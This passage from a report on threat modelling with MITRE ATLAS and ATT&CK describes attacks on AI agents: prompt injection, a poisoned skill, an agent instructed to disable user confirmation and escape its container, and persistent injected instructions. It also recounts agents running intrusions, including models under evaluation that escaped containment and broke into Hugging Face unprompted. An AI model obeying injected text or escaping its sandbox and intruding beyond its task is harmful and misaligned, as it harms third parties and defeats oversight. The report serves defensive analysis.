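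The only new case study in that release was the one about phishing pages, so these techniques were added without new examples. A good example followed in November. Zenity's researchers found an email inbox managed by an agent, got the agent to reveal its tools and data sources, and then had it email them private customer records. Zenity had built the agent itself, modelling it on a customer-service agent at the consultancy McKinsey. The case is good evidence that the attack works on a realistic system, but it does not show how often anyone attacks such systems.

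### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, originally called ClawdBot, is a personal assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through their usual chat apps. It can run commands on the device, and users can extend it with downloadable skills. Researchers published four attacks on it in ten days. MITRE had recorded all four in ATLAS by 6 February 2026 and issued a report on them three days later.

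| Date | Case study | Way in | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | AML.CS0048 | Control pages exposed to the internet, some with no login | They read the credentials for connected services, then told the agent through its chat window to run commands, and gained full control of its container (the isolated environment it runs in) |
| 26 January | AML.CS0049 | A poisoned skill in a public registry | Hidden instructions made the agent run a command that contacted the researcher's server |
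| 1 February | AML.CS0050 | A link that the user clicks | A script stole the agent's login token, turned off user confirmation, escaped the container and ran commands on the computer itself |
| 3 February | AML.CS0051 | A web page that the agent reads | Hidden text made the agent run a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending orders |

MITRE's analysts mapped each attack to ATLAS, then combined the attack paths in one graph to find recurring techniques. These were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026) calls them "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

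A technique can be common without being a chokepoint in the strict sense of a step the attacker cannot avoid. Three of the four attack descriptions include someone giving the agent malicious instructions. The one-click attack used a browser script and a stolen token instead, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it. Limiting the commands OpenClaw can run might have weakened all four attacks, but the one-click attacker first changed the agent's settings, so the limit would have to be placed where those settings could not remove it.

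A team can test a suspected chokepoint by deleting the technique from its graph and checking which paths still lead to harm. It then has to ask whether an attacker could replace the deleted step with another. Because the graph has only four paths, all from the same product, the answer may not apply to other agents.

MITRE says it found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but the text of the report does not identify them. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool is probably one, because it was new that month and matches the poisoned skill. At least five of the techniques in the report's main table are not new, because Zenity contributed them in September. The word "unique" is also confusing, because MITRE adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere.

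The same table links techniques to mitigations, but three entries are marked only "Still Under Investigation". One of them is Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE had just named as one of the most common techniques. MITRE published it quickly, before it had a mitigation to list.

MITRE calls the four cases "critical incidents" in the report but classes them all as exercises in the data file. This matters for the claim that adversaries rely on these techniques, because the people using them here were researchers. According to the report, the poisoned skill got more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, helped by a flaw in the registry that made it look trustworthy. According to the case study, 16 users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The larger figure was probably inflated through the flaw.

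OpenClaw's developers also use ATLAS. In their guide to contributing to the project's threat model, they ask people to describe how an attacker would chain several threats together. The maintainers map these descriptions to ATLAS, so someone who understands an attack can report it without knowing the catalogue.

### Counting incidents and exercises

The July 2026 file has 18 incidents and 50 exercises. The table sorts them by the date MITRE gives for the attack, and also sorts the incidents by who reported them.

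| Year | Exercises | Incidents | Reported by a security company | Reported by the maker or operator of the attacked service | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
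| 2026 (to July) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The years are approximate. For example, MITRE dates the exercise on expired domains to June 2024, although Carlini and colleagues published that work in 2023. The classification of some cases as incidents is also debatable. The Clearview AI case of 2020 would be an exercise by the usual test, because security researchers were the ones who got into the company's code repository.

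Security companies carried out 27 of the 50 exercises, and Microsoft's security teams another four. Most of the rest came from academics and independent researchers. One blog, Embrace the Red, accounts for five.

The proportion of case studies that describe incidents has fallen slightly, from 10 of the first 33 to 8 of the 35 that MITRE has added since September 2025.

### Who reports attacks, and which ones

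A security company has good reason to publish an attack that its product can stop. Zenity, which secures AI agents, also demonstrates attacks on them. iProov sells face verification, and its red team showed that a deepfake could get past a competing type of check. These attacks may be real, but customers' fears and vendors' products influence which ones people look for. Some companies, such as Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky, have been more self-critical, and these two supplied three early exercises against their own detectors.

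Vendors may also describe their findings more dramatically than ATLAS does. Trend Micro presents its contribution, AML.CS0028, as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but ATLAS lists it as an exercise. The researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. Outsiders could make changes to about 70% of them. An attacker could have replaced the AI models in some of the registries, but the record contains no report that anyone did.

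Victims report attacks much less often. Among the 18 incidents, no bank, hospital or other ordinary business reported an attack on an AI system it had bought or built for its own use. The six reports from inside the attacked service all came from technology suppliers, such as Amazon, Anthropic and the identity-checking company ID.me. Some victims presumably never noticed, and others had little to gain from telling the public. The ShadowRay case study, for example, names none of the organisations affected.

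The exercises are also skewed towards attacks that are easy to demonstrate. A researcher may need only an ordinary account, some text and a few hours to test a prompt injection. Poisoning a commercial model's training data could take months, might be illegal and would be hard to confirm from outside. At least 20 of the 50 exercises have "prompt injection" in their titles or descriptions. Among the 18 incidents, only the Skynet malware entry does, and its injection failed. In the Amazon Q incident, the attacker also wrote a malicious prompt but delivered it by changing the product's code.

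Most of the incidents look different from the exercises. Four involved malicious packages, models or code that users might install, and three were frauds against identity checks or tools for committing them. In two others, criminals used stolen credentials to get into paid AI services. Sysdig, which reported one of these, estimated that the victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day for a single model.

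Well-known products also get more attention. About a third of the exercises targeted ChatGPT, Claude, or an assistant from Microsoft or Google. An obscure product may have no published attacks only because nobody has looked for them.

### What the number of cases can show

Suppose attackers use one technique 200 times and another 2,000 times. Of the attacks using the first, 10% become case studies. Only 0.5% of those using the second do, because victims rarely notice them. The catalogue would then contain 20 cases of the first technique and 10 of the second, so the first would look twice as common even though attackers used it a tenth as often.

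Nobody knows what share of attacks is reported, so a count of ATLAS cases cannot be turned into a probability of attack. Including exercises makes this worse, because they depend on what researchers choose to study. Mapping conventions also affect how often a technique appears. Almost any attack on a model involves some form of access to it, so the techniques under AI Model Access will appear often whether or not blocking them is practical.

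Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of exercises rose from 7 in 2023 to 15 in 2025, but Secure AI was bringing in more cases during that period and there were more agents to attack. The 2026 figure is incomplete, since MITRE will probably add more of this year's attacks later.

The cases are better evidence of what is possible than of how common it is. One well-documented incident shows that somebody had the means and motive to use a technique. Several cases can show what usually comes before a technique and what it leads to, which helps a team draw attack paths. If two techniques appear together in many unrelated cases, a team that finds one in its own system should look for the other. A technique with no cases could still be common, especially if it leaves few traces.

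In the OpenClaw report, MITRE uses maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". This may be a reasonable way to sort a long list, but the proxy is weak because a single incident is enough for the top label.

### The AI Incident Database and CVE

The AI Incident Database collects harmful events whether or not an attack caused them, which makes it much larger than ATLAS. Its editors require at least one report for each event and group reports of the same event together. A mostly automated tracker at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was adding about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the trade-press article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. What gets into collections like these depends largely on news coverage, so a deepfake of a celebrity is more likely to appear than the theft of a fraud-detection model.

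Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE operates for the US government, gives each publicly disclosed flaw in software or hardware its own identifier, whether or not anyone has exploited it. EchoLeak, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending an email. It has a CVE number, but there is no evidence that a real attacker exploited it.

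| Collection | What one record covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | One attack, broken into mapped steps | Attacks that nobody has published or submitted |
| AI Incident Database | One harmful event involving AI | Harms without a report, and often the technical details |
| CVE | One flaw in a particular product | Attacks that use a product as designed, and flaws that the vendor does not accept |

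Scanners that check software for known flaws often miss those in AI products. Researchers at Lumia showed that an intruder on someone's computer could steal login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop apps. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft said the attack did not cross a security boundary that would justify a CVE. ATLAS lists the attack as AML.CS0036. Ray's lack of a login does have a CVE number, but Anyscale disputes it, so the scanners do not show it. A team that relied on them would not have known that its clusters were at risk.

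Only four ATLAS case studies link to the AI Incident Database, and six refer to CVE entries. These links are among the ordinary references or in the text, so a program has to search for them. They are useful for finding more evidence, but the collections classify events differently. For example, ChatGPT's recommendation of an invented software package is Incident 731 in the AI Incident Database, but ATLAS classifies it as an exercise. Anyone who combines the collections has to remove duplicates like this one and decide which definition of an incident to use.

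### How far behind the catalogue is

A catalogue of known attacks will always be somewhat out of date. MITRE has tried to reduce this lag by including techniques before criminals use them, with a maturity label to show how strong the evidence is. This helps with attacks that researchers have already tried on realistic systems, but few entries are at an earlier stage.

MITRE has also tried to publish faster. It moved to monthly releases and, with the help of Secure AI, created a format called the Rapid Response Report. The OpenClaw investigation appears to be the first of these reports, and MITRE describes it as the start of a series on agents. The four OpenClaw attacks had ATLAS records within 3 to 12 days.

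Most cases still take far longer to enter the catalogue. For the 23 case studies that MITRE created between January and July 2026, the median gap between the attack and its record was about ten months. MITRE created none of the 23 in April or May, so a monthly release does not always bring new cases. Creation dates can also be misleading. The ShadowRay record is dated March 2025, but Colter and colleagues had already announced the case in September 2024.

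Other collections have the same difficulty. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, which Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database presented at a US government workshop in May 2026, proposes "nowcasting" measures. Nowcasting means estimating what is happening now from reports that are still incomplete, as public health agencies do during an epidemic.

A delay in publishing a case study matters less when the technique is already in the catalogue. EchoLeak dates from May 2025, and ATLAS did not publish a case study of it until June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. But ATLAS already had a case study of Zenity's earlier attack on Copilot, which also began with an email whose instructions the assistant retrieved and followed. A team that had read it could have tested for the same weakness before EchoLeak became known.

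## Mapping attacks carried out by AI agents

In most of the attacks described so far, people attacked AI systems. Attackers also use AI against ordinary networks, and some now let an agent carry out most of the attack. Analysts can map such an agent's actions using ATT&CK and ATLAS, but neither has an obvious place to record whether a person or the agent decided to take them.

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

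The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes ATLAS as covering techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems". ATT&CK covers intrusions whatever tools the intruder uses. An analyst choosing between them should ask whether AI was the target, the tool or both.

| Attack | Role of AI | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| A customer tricks the bank's assistant into revealing someone else's details | Target | ATLAS |
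| An intruder has a chatbot write malware, then uses it to steal payroll records | Tool | ATT&CK |
| Criminals' agent breaks into the bank's network and copies the weights of its fraud model | Tool and target | Both |
| A planted document makes the bank's own agent collect passwords from the bank's servers | Target, then tool | Both |

MITRE doesn't keep strictly to this division. ATLAS has a case study of SesameOp (AML.CS0042), a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so its traffic blended in with legitimate use of an AI service. By the test above, SesameOp belongs in ATT&CK, because the attacker used AI only as a channel. Zenity, which contributed the case, says it inspired the ATLAS technique AI Service API. A team that looks for attackers' uses of AI only in ATT&CK will miss entries like this one.

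### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Much of what is known about how attackers use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found them. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger number banned in that period because there was enough detail about each one to map its activity.

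The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity, picked out the techniques in it and mapped them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in the Enterprise section. About 99% of the observations were Enterprise techniques, and the rest came from the section on mobile devices.

| ATT&CK entry (version 18) | Share of accounts | What people used Claude for |
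|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities (T1587) | 69% | Writing and improving attack tools, nearly always malware |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 64.7% | Disguising code so that security software misses it |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% | Gathering files from a compromised machine |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | 54.9% | Disabling or bypassing security tools |
| Process Injection (T1055) | 30.3% | Running malicious code inside a trusted program |
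| Any lateral movement | 6.5% | Moving from one compromised machine to the next |

Most people wanted help with preparation. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up only 8.7% of the observations. Some techniques that are common in ordinary intrusions, such as attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the system that manages accounts in many Windows networks, were also uncommon here.

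These figures describe what people used Claude for, which may be quite different from what they did in the whole attack. An intruder who already has a good program for moving between machines has no reason to ask Claude for another. People also switch models during an attack. VentureBeat reported that attackers who breached Mexican government systems turned to ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement when Claude "hit a wall". A study based on Anthropic's records would miss that part of the attack.

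Every observation fitted an ATT&CK entry. This is weak evidence that ATT&CK is complete, because the researchers were looking for ATT&CK techniques. Any behaviour without an identifier would have stayed in the summaries. Guru and colleagues argue that this happened to the most important behaviour. They also do not report that a second analyst checked the labels, although analysts often disagree about them.

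Part of the mapping is already out of date because MITRE has since split Defense Evasion into two tactics. It was the largest tactic in the study, appearing in 84.4% of the accounts. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide to version 20, lists the techniques under each new tactic. Obfuscated Files or Information is under Stealth, but Impair Defenses is under neither. Anyone comparing next year's attackers with these 832 accounts will have to remap one of the two sets.

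### Anthropic's risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clear the person's malicious intent was, how skilled they seemed, what other intelligence said about them and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude graded their technical skill from their prompts and their use of tools.
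- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm, and through which interface. The API and coding agents such as Claude Code get the most points because people can use them to automate an attack.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators.

Security risk formulas traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. That makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, but Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserved a defender's attention. They give two examples of accounts that would score zero under multiplication, even though Anthropic would want to know about them. In one, an inexperienced user with no bad intent experiments with a coding agent and ends up with an exploit that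 can spread by itself. In the other, a criminal uses Claude to build working malware, but nobody has yet found a victim.

The cost of adding is that very different accounts can get the same total. The scores below are invented.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product, with each part as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: working malware, no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
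| B: moderate on everything | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.22 |

A score of 60 does not by itself show whether anyone has been harmed. The researchers acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

A sum also depends on the weights. If the maximum scores were 25, 25 and 50 instead of 35, 35 and 30, account A would get 43 points and account B 62. With a product, changing the maximums would not change the order. The choice of 35, 35 and 30 is therefore a judgement about what matters, and a team that borrows the method should choose its own maximums and show the three scores next to the total.

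### What the scores show

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were moving from preparation towards live operations. The most common techniques changed little, but there were small shifts in that direction. Account Discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a compromised system, became 8.9% more frequent, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%.

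There are other possible explanations, and the researchers accept that better detection may have contributed. The selection of accounts could also have changed, for example if investigators wrote fuller notes on serious cases later in the year. Because the 33% and 56% are shares of accounts above a cut-off, a small rise in scores could raise the share a lot if many accounts were just below the cut-off. The study is evidence that the accounts Anthropic caught and could describe were more worrying in the second half. It cannot show how many attackers use AI or whether their number is growing, although the researchers say it is.

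The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques in each half of the year. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago this breadth might have indicated a well-resourced and mature operation, but many people can now manage it with a model's help.

Technical skill was hardly better. It had a correlation of 0.28 with the score after the researchers removed the points for skill. The choice of interface also made no significant difference, even though the score gives extra points for some interfaces. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so there were relatively few others to compare them with.

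Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since the researchers list lateral movement among its most heavily weighted activities. The score's weak correlation with the number of techniques is less open to this objection, because that number is not a listed part of the score. But the score still reflects Anthropic's opinion of the risk, not damage done. The same team designed the score, applied it and interpreted the results, and an outsider cannot repeat the work without Anthropic's records.

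### GTG-1002

One attacker, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic disclosed the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. VentureBeat reported that the group was suspected of working for the Chinese state, that it had 30 targets around the world, and that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations.

The operators ran Claude Code on a machine set up for security testing and connected it to open-source attack tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving tools to a model. The agent scanned the targets' public services and got in through a flaw in a web server. It collected keys and access tokens there, used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, and gathered tens of thousands of internal records. It changed its approach when it encountered systems nobody had planned for. The operators set the strategy and directed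 the final download.

Guru and colleagues mapped this attacker's activity to 30 techniques under 13 tactics. That is more than the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The listed techniques do not explain why this attacker was the most dangerous in the study.

MITRE's own record of the campaign in ATT&CK is *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a file for version 19. It lists 26 entries in alphabetical order, each with a sentence or so on what happened. Of these, 22 describe the adversary using, tasking or configuring Claude Code to do something. The wording is the same whether a person typed a specific command or the agent decided the next step on its own. Some of the missing information is available, but only in the comments or in Anthropic's account.

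| ATT&CK entry | What happened | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Active Scanning (T1595) | Claude Code scanned the target's infrastructure | Claude Code chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator |
| Automated Collection (T1119) | Claude Code collected and processed large amounts of data | Claude Code, without human direction |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | The data left the victim's network | The operators, after reviewing a summary that Claude Code had written |

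MITRE's 26 entries also leave out Remote Services: SSH, Exploitation of Remote Services and Archive Collected Data, all of which Guru and colleagues mention. The first two are techniques for lateral movement, the behaviour that best marked a high-risk attacker in Anthropic's study. No entry on MITRE's list covers it, so a defender who relied on the list would see no sign of it. MITRE's *Campaigns* page, which explains these records, warns that they cover only the techniques available in public reporting.

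Whether a person or an AI agent chooses each step of an attack affects how fast the attack moves and where it can be interrupted. If a person has to read the results and choose the next step, defenders may have hours between steps, whereas an agent can act on a stolen password at once. GTG-1002 depended on an outside company's model for most of its work, so the company could disrupt the campaign by closing accounts, which no victim could have done.

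Anthropic wants MITRE to add categories to ATT&CK that cut across the existing techniques and cover an agent's decisions and how it links steps together. "Autonomous orchestration" arguably shouldn't be a technique like any other, because MITRE has tended to separate techniques when defenders detect or prevent them differently, and a scan looks much the same in the victim's logs whether a person or an agent ordered it. A label on each step, or on the whole campaign, would fit better. Until the catalogues have one, a team can add two columns to its own mappings, one for who or what carried out each step and one for who or what chose it. The team will often have to enter "unknown", especially when it has only the victim's logs.

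### What ATT&CK version 20 added

MITRE released version 20 four months after Anthropic's study and says it includes both "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques. Rees names three of the five new Enterprise techniques:

- **Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698)**, under Execution.
- **Direct Prompt Injection (T1699)**, also under Execution.
- **Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696)**, under Stealth, with two sub-techniques. The name suggests getting past checks that are meant to stop bots, which attackers did long before they had language models.

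The release also covers data theft through AI agents, according to 三村. Some older entries deal with attackers' own use of AI. Version 19 of ATT&CK introduced Query Public AI Services (T1682), for reconnaissance, and Generate Content (T1683). The security company SCYTHE says their inclusion proves that attackers already use these methods, since ATT&CK "doesn't add techniques based on speculation". That is broadly right, although ATT&CK does accept some red-team research. MITRE's record of GTG-1002 classifies Claude Code's notes on the attack's progress as Generate Content.

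Version 20 also adds a campaign record for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, almost certainly the one that Gambit Security uncovered. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) summarises Gambit's findings. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the attacker got into at least nine public bodies, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records, about 150 gigabytes of data.

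In the Mexico campaign, the attacker mixed manual work with AI automation and, according to VentureBeat, repeatedly asked Claude which other systems to target and where else the data might be. GTG-1002's agent, by contrast, made many of the tactical decisions itself. The two campaigns could still produce similar lists of techniques, because both involved breaking into government systems, exploring them and copying data.

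The new entries therefore close only part of the gap. Analysts can now use ATT&CK to record that an attacker hijacked a victim's assistant, and they have a second documented campaign in which AI did some of the work. But prompt injection covers taking control of someone else's agent, whereas GTG-1002 built its attack around an agent it controlled from the start. None of the entries above distinguishes an agent that chose its own next step from one that followed an order.

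AI may also make it harder to identify attackers from their techniques. Trend Micro describes two campaigns that used AI agents against government and financial organisations in Latin America. The campaigns shared several tools and had strikingly similar tactics, which would normally suggest a single group. Trend Micro thinks they were separate, mainly because one worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. If attackers increasingly let similar models choose their tools, these overlaps will probably become more common, and matching techniques will be weaker evidence that the same people were responsible.

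The technique lists also give little idea of how much skill an attack needed. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes an attacker with no demonstrated knowledge of operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Within hours of entering the utility's office network, the attacker had found a route towards those systems and was trying to use it. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, adds that such attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". Even so, a threat model that rules out unskilled attackers because industrial systems are too obscure for them would need revising.

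### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the Mexican breach and the GTG-1002 campaign, people intended to break in. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation got out of the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which runs the public repository of AI models. No human directed them to break in.

Both catalogues are written around an adversary. In ATLAS, MITRE's definition of Resource Development begins "The adversary is trying to", and the other tactics are also goals. This works well when the adversary is a criminal or a spy. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an analyst could name as the adversary either the models, which took the actions, or OpenAI, which was running the evaluation but had not ordered an attack. The analyst could also call the intrusion an accident with no adversary, but it might then fall outside both catalogues,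 even though Hugging Face had to deal with it like any other intrusion.

Techniques are the easiest to map, because using a stolen password is the same technique whether a person or a model does it. Tactics are harder because they refer to a purpose. An analyst can classify each step by what it made possible instead of guessing the model's purpose. If an agent copies a password and then uses it to log in to another machine, the path is Credential Access followed by Lateral Movement. Classifying steps this way is also good practice with human attackers, since analysts seldom have direct evidence of their intentions.

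The case would also have to be classified in ATLAS as either an incident or an exercise. OpenAI was testing its own models, as in an exercise, but Hugging Face had not consented to be a target. "Incident" is the better label because the important fact for everyone except OpenAI is that an outsider got in without permission. A technique's maturity label could also depend on whether MITRE counts a model under evaluation as a threat actor. If it doesn't, a technique that helped cause a real intrusion could still be labelled only Demonstrated, not Realized.

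ATT&CK's definition of a campaign fits attacks by AI agents slightly better. MITRE uses the word for any group of intrusions over a specific period "with common targets and objectives", even if nobody knows who was behind them. In that case the record refers to "threat actors", which would be misleading for an AI agent because it suggests unidentified people.

| Case | Who wanted the intrusion | Who or what chose the steps |
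|---|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | A human attacker | The attacker, with advice from Claude and ChatGPT |
| GTG-1002 | Human operators | Mostly Claude Code, under the operators' strategy |
| Hugging Face | No human | The models |

AI agents mainly affect the list of possible attackers in a threat model. Modellers usually ask who would want to attack the system and what they could gain. Those questions would not have led anyone at Hugging Face to consider another company's evaluation, and they would not lead the bank to consider its own assistant. The bank should therefore add to the list an agent, its own or someone else's, that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, even if no one has a motive for them. The modeller can then trace paths from what that agent can reach, such as its tools, stored passwords and network connections, just as for an intruder who had taken control of it.

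Limits on an agent's permissions work whether or not an attacker is giving it instructions. Filters for injected text do not help if no text has been injected, and the threat of prosecution does not deter a model. Banning accounts, as Anthropic did with the 832 in its study, works only if there is a customer to ban. In an evaluation, the organisation running the models has to be able to notice what they are doing and stop them.

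## Choosing between ATLAS and other lists of AI threats

ATLAS is one of several public lists that help a team work out what could go wrong with an AI system. The lists overlap, but each ATLAS entry describes something an attacker does, while entries in other lists may describe types of attack, weaknesses in the system or layers of its architecture.

Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, lists the four questions threat modellers traditionally ask: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? ATLAS, like most of the alternatives, helps with the second question, but Cheah warns that a taxonomy alone is not enough.

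| Framework | What one entry is | What it rests on | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | An attacker's action | Recorded attacks, demonstrations and research | Attack paths, red-team exercises, incident reports | Threats that nobody has demonstrated |
| NIST's taxonomy | A type of attack | Research literature | Agreeing on definitions, finding research | Showing the order of steps |
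| OWASP Top 10 lists | A risk or weakness in an application | Contributors' judgement | Design reviews, briefing developers | Completeness, describing attackers |
| STRIDE | A kind of security failure | Reasoning from a diagram of the system | Checking every component, including ordinary software | Explaining how an attack on a model works |
| MAESTRO | A threat within an architectural layer | Reasoning from a general design for agent systems | Systems with several agents | Recording incidents |
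| Promptware kill chain | A stage of an attack | 36 incidents and studies | Explaining what can follow a prompt injection | Attacks that don't use prompts |

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST (2025) is the current final edition of the US government's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It first separates predictive from generative AI, then sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, such as making a system unavailable or extracting private data. Each type of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection.

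The taxonomy is based on a literature review with more than 400 references. According to the OECD, it pairs each category of attack with defences and assesses their limitations. This makes it useful for finding out why a defence might fail. It is less useful for describing an incident, because its categories don't show what the attacker did first or what each step made possible.

Sorting attacks by objective also produces duplicates. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning has three NIST identifiers and that Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs describe the same attack with different aims. A team that counted identifiers would therefore count some attacks more than once.

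Hamin and four co-authors published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. It is numbered SP 2400-102, so anyone searching for the older AI 100-2 series may miss it. The abstract uses "SI systems" to mean AI systems. In September 2026 an executive order told US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. The order did not change the legal definition, so readers shouldn't assume that the draft covers only a more powerful future technology. The abstract describes the same hierarchy as in 2025, but details may change after the comments, so the 2025 edition is safer to cite for now.

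### OWASP's Top 10 lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. It has a similar list for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and poisoned memory.

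Many of these entries describe flaws that developers can fix. If the bank's assistant can send email to anyone, it has excessive agency even if no one attacks it. ATLAS has no technique for this because its techniques are attackers' actions, and granting too many permissions is the bank's mistake. ATLAS covers the problem only indirectly, through mitigations that limit what an agent may do.

A list of ten is easy to remember and to show to a development team. But it leaves out a great deal, so a team that has dealt with all ten entries cannot conclude that its system is secure. The ranking reflects contributors' opinions, not how often attacks happen. Kiribuchi and colleagues add that the language-model list gives little insight into attackers' capabilities and may not suit other kinds of AI. The bank would do better to use OWASP's separate machine-learning list for its fraud model.

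### STRIDE and MAESTRO

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft popularised it through a book in 2004. It is named after six kinds of security failure: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The modeller draws a diagram of the system and considers each kind of failure for every component and connection. This method needs no record of past attacks, so it works on new kinds of system. But it produces long lists of threats with no evidence about which ones attackers use.

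Cheah argues that generative AI makes this method harder to apply in two ways. A model's output varies between runs, but security properties are supposed to hold every time. Natural language also makes it hard to separate instructions from information. The first problem affects testing more than the listing of threats, since a leak is information disclosure whether it happens on every attempt or on one in 200. The second is more serious because modellers who use STRIDE focus on points where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, while a language model reads text from both parts as a single sequence. A diagram that shows "user input" as the model's only source of text will hide most indirect injection.

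In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published MAESTRO for systems built from agents. It has seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and other agents. The modeller lists threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another.

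MAESTRO is more specific to AI than STRIDE. For instance, a modeller working through the evaluation and observability layer would have to consider whether an attacker could corrupt the tests or logs the team relies on. But naming a layer only identifies where a problem is. A problem in "data operations" could be a poisoned training set, an edited wiki page or a stolen database, and each needs a different defence.

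### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that people underestimate prompt injection because they compare it with SQL injection. An SQL injection usually affects one database, whereas a prompt injection can use whatever permissions the application has. They use the word promptware for text, images or audio that make a model carry out malicious actions, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

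1. **Initial access:** the attacker gets instructions into the text or other input that the model reads.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model past its safety training or the developer's rules.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected instructions make the model find out what data and tools it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive in a stored document or in the application's long-term memory.
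5. **Command and control:** the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the result they wanted, such as stolen data.

Attackers can skip or combine stages, although command and control depends on persistence. The chain also distinguishes persistence through a poisoned document, which has an effect only when a search fetches it, from persistence through a poisoned memory, which can affect every later conversation.

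Matching the stages of the promptware chain to ATLAS tactics by name alone can cause errors. Reconnaissance in ATLAS is preparation for an attack, but in the promptware chain it happens after the injection, so an ATLAS analyst would call it Discovery. Privilege escalation only partly matches, because in the promptware chain it means getting the model to do something it would otherwise refuse, even if the model gains no new permissions. The ATLAS entry for LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) mentions both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion as purposes, so the analyst has to check what the attacker gained from the jailbreak.

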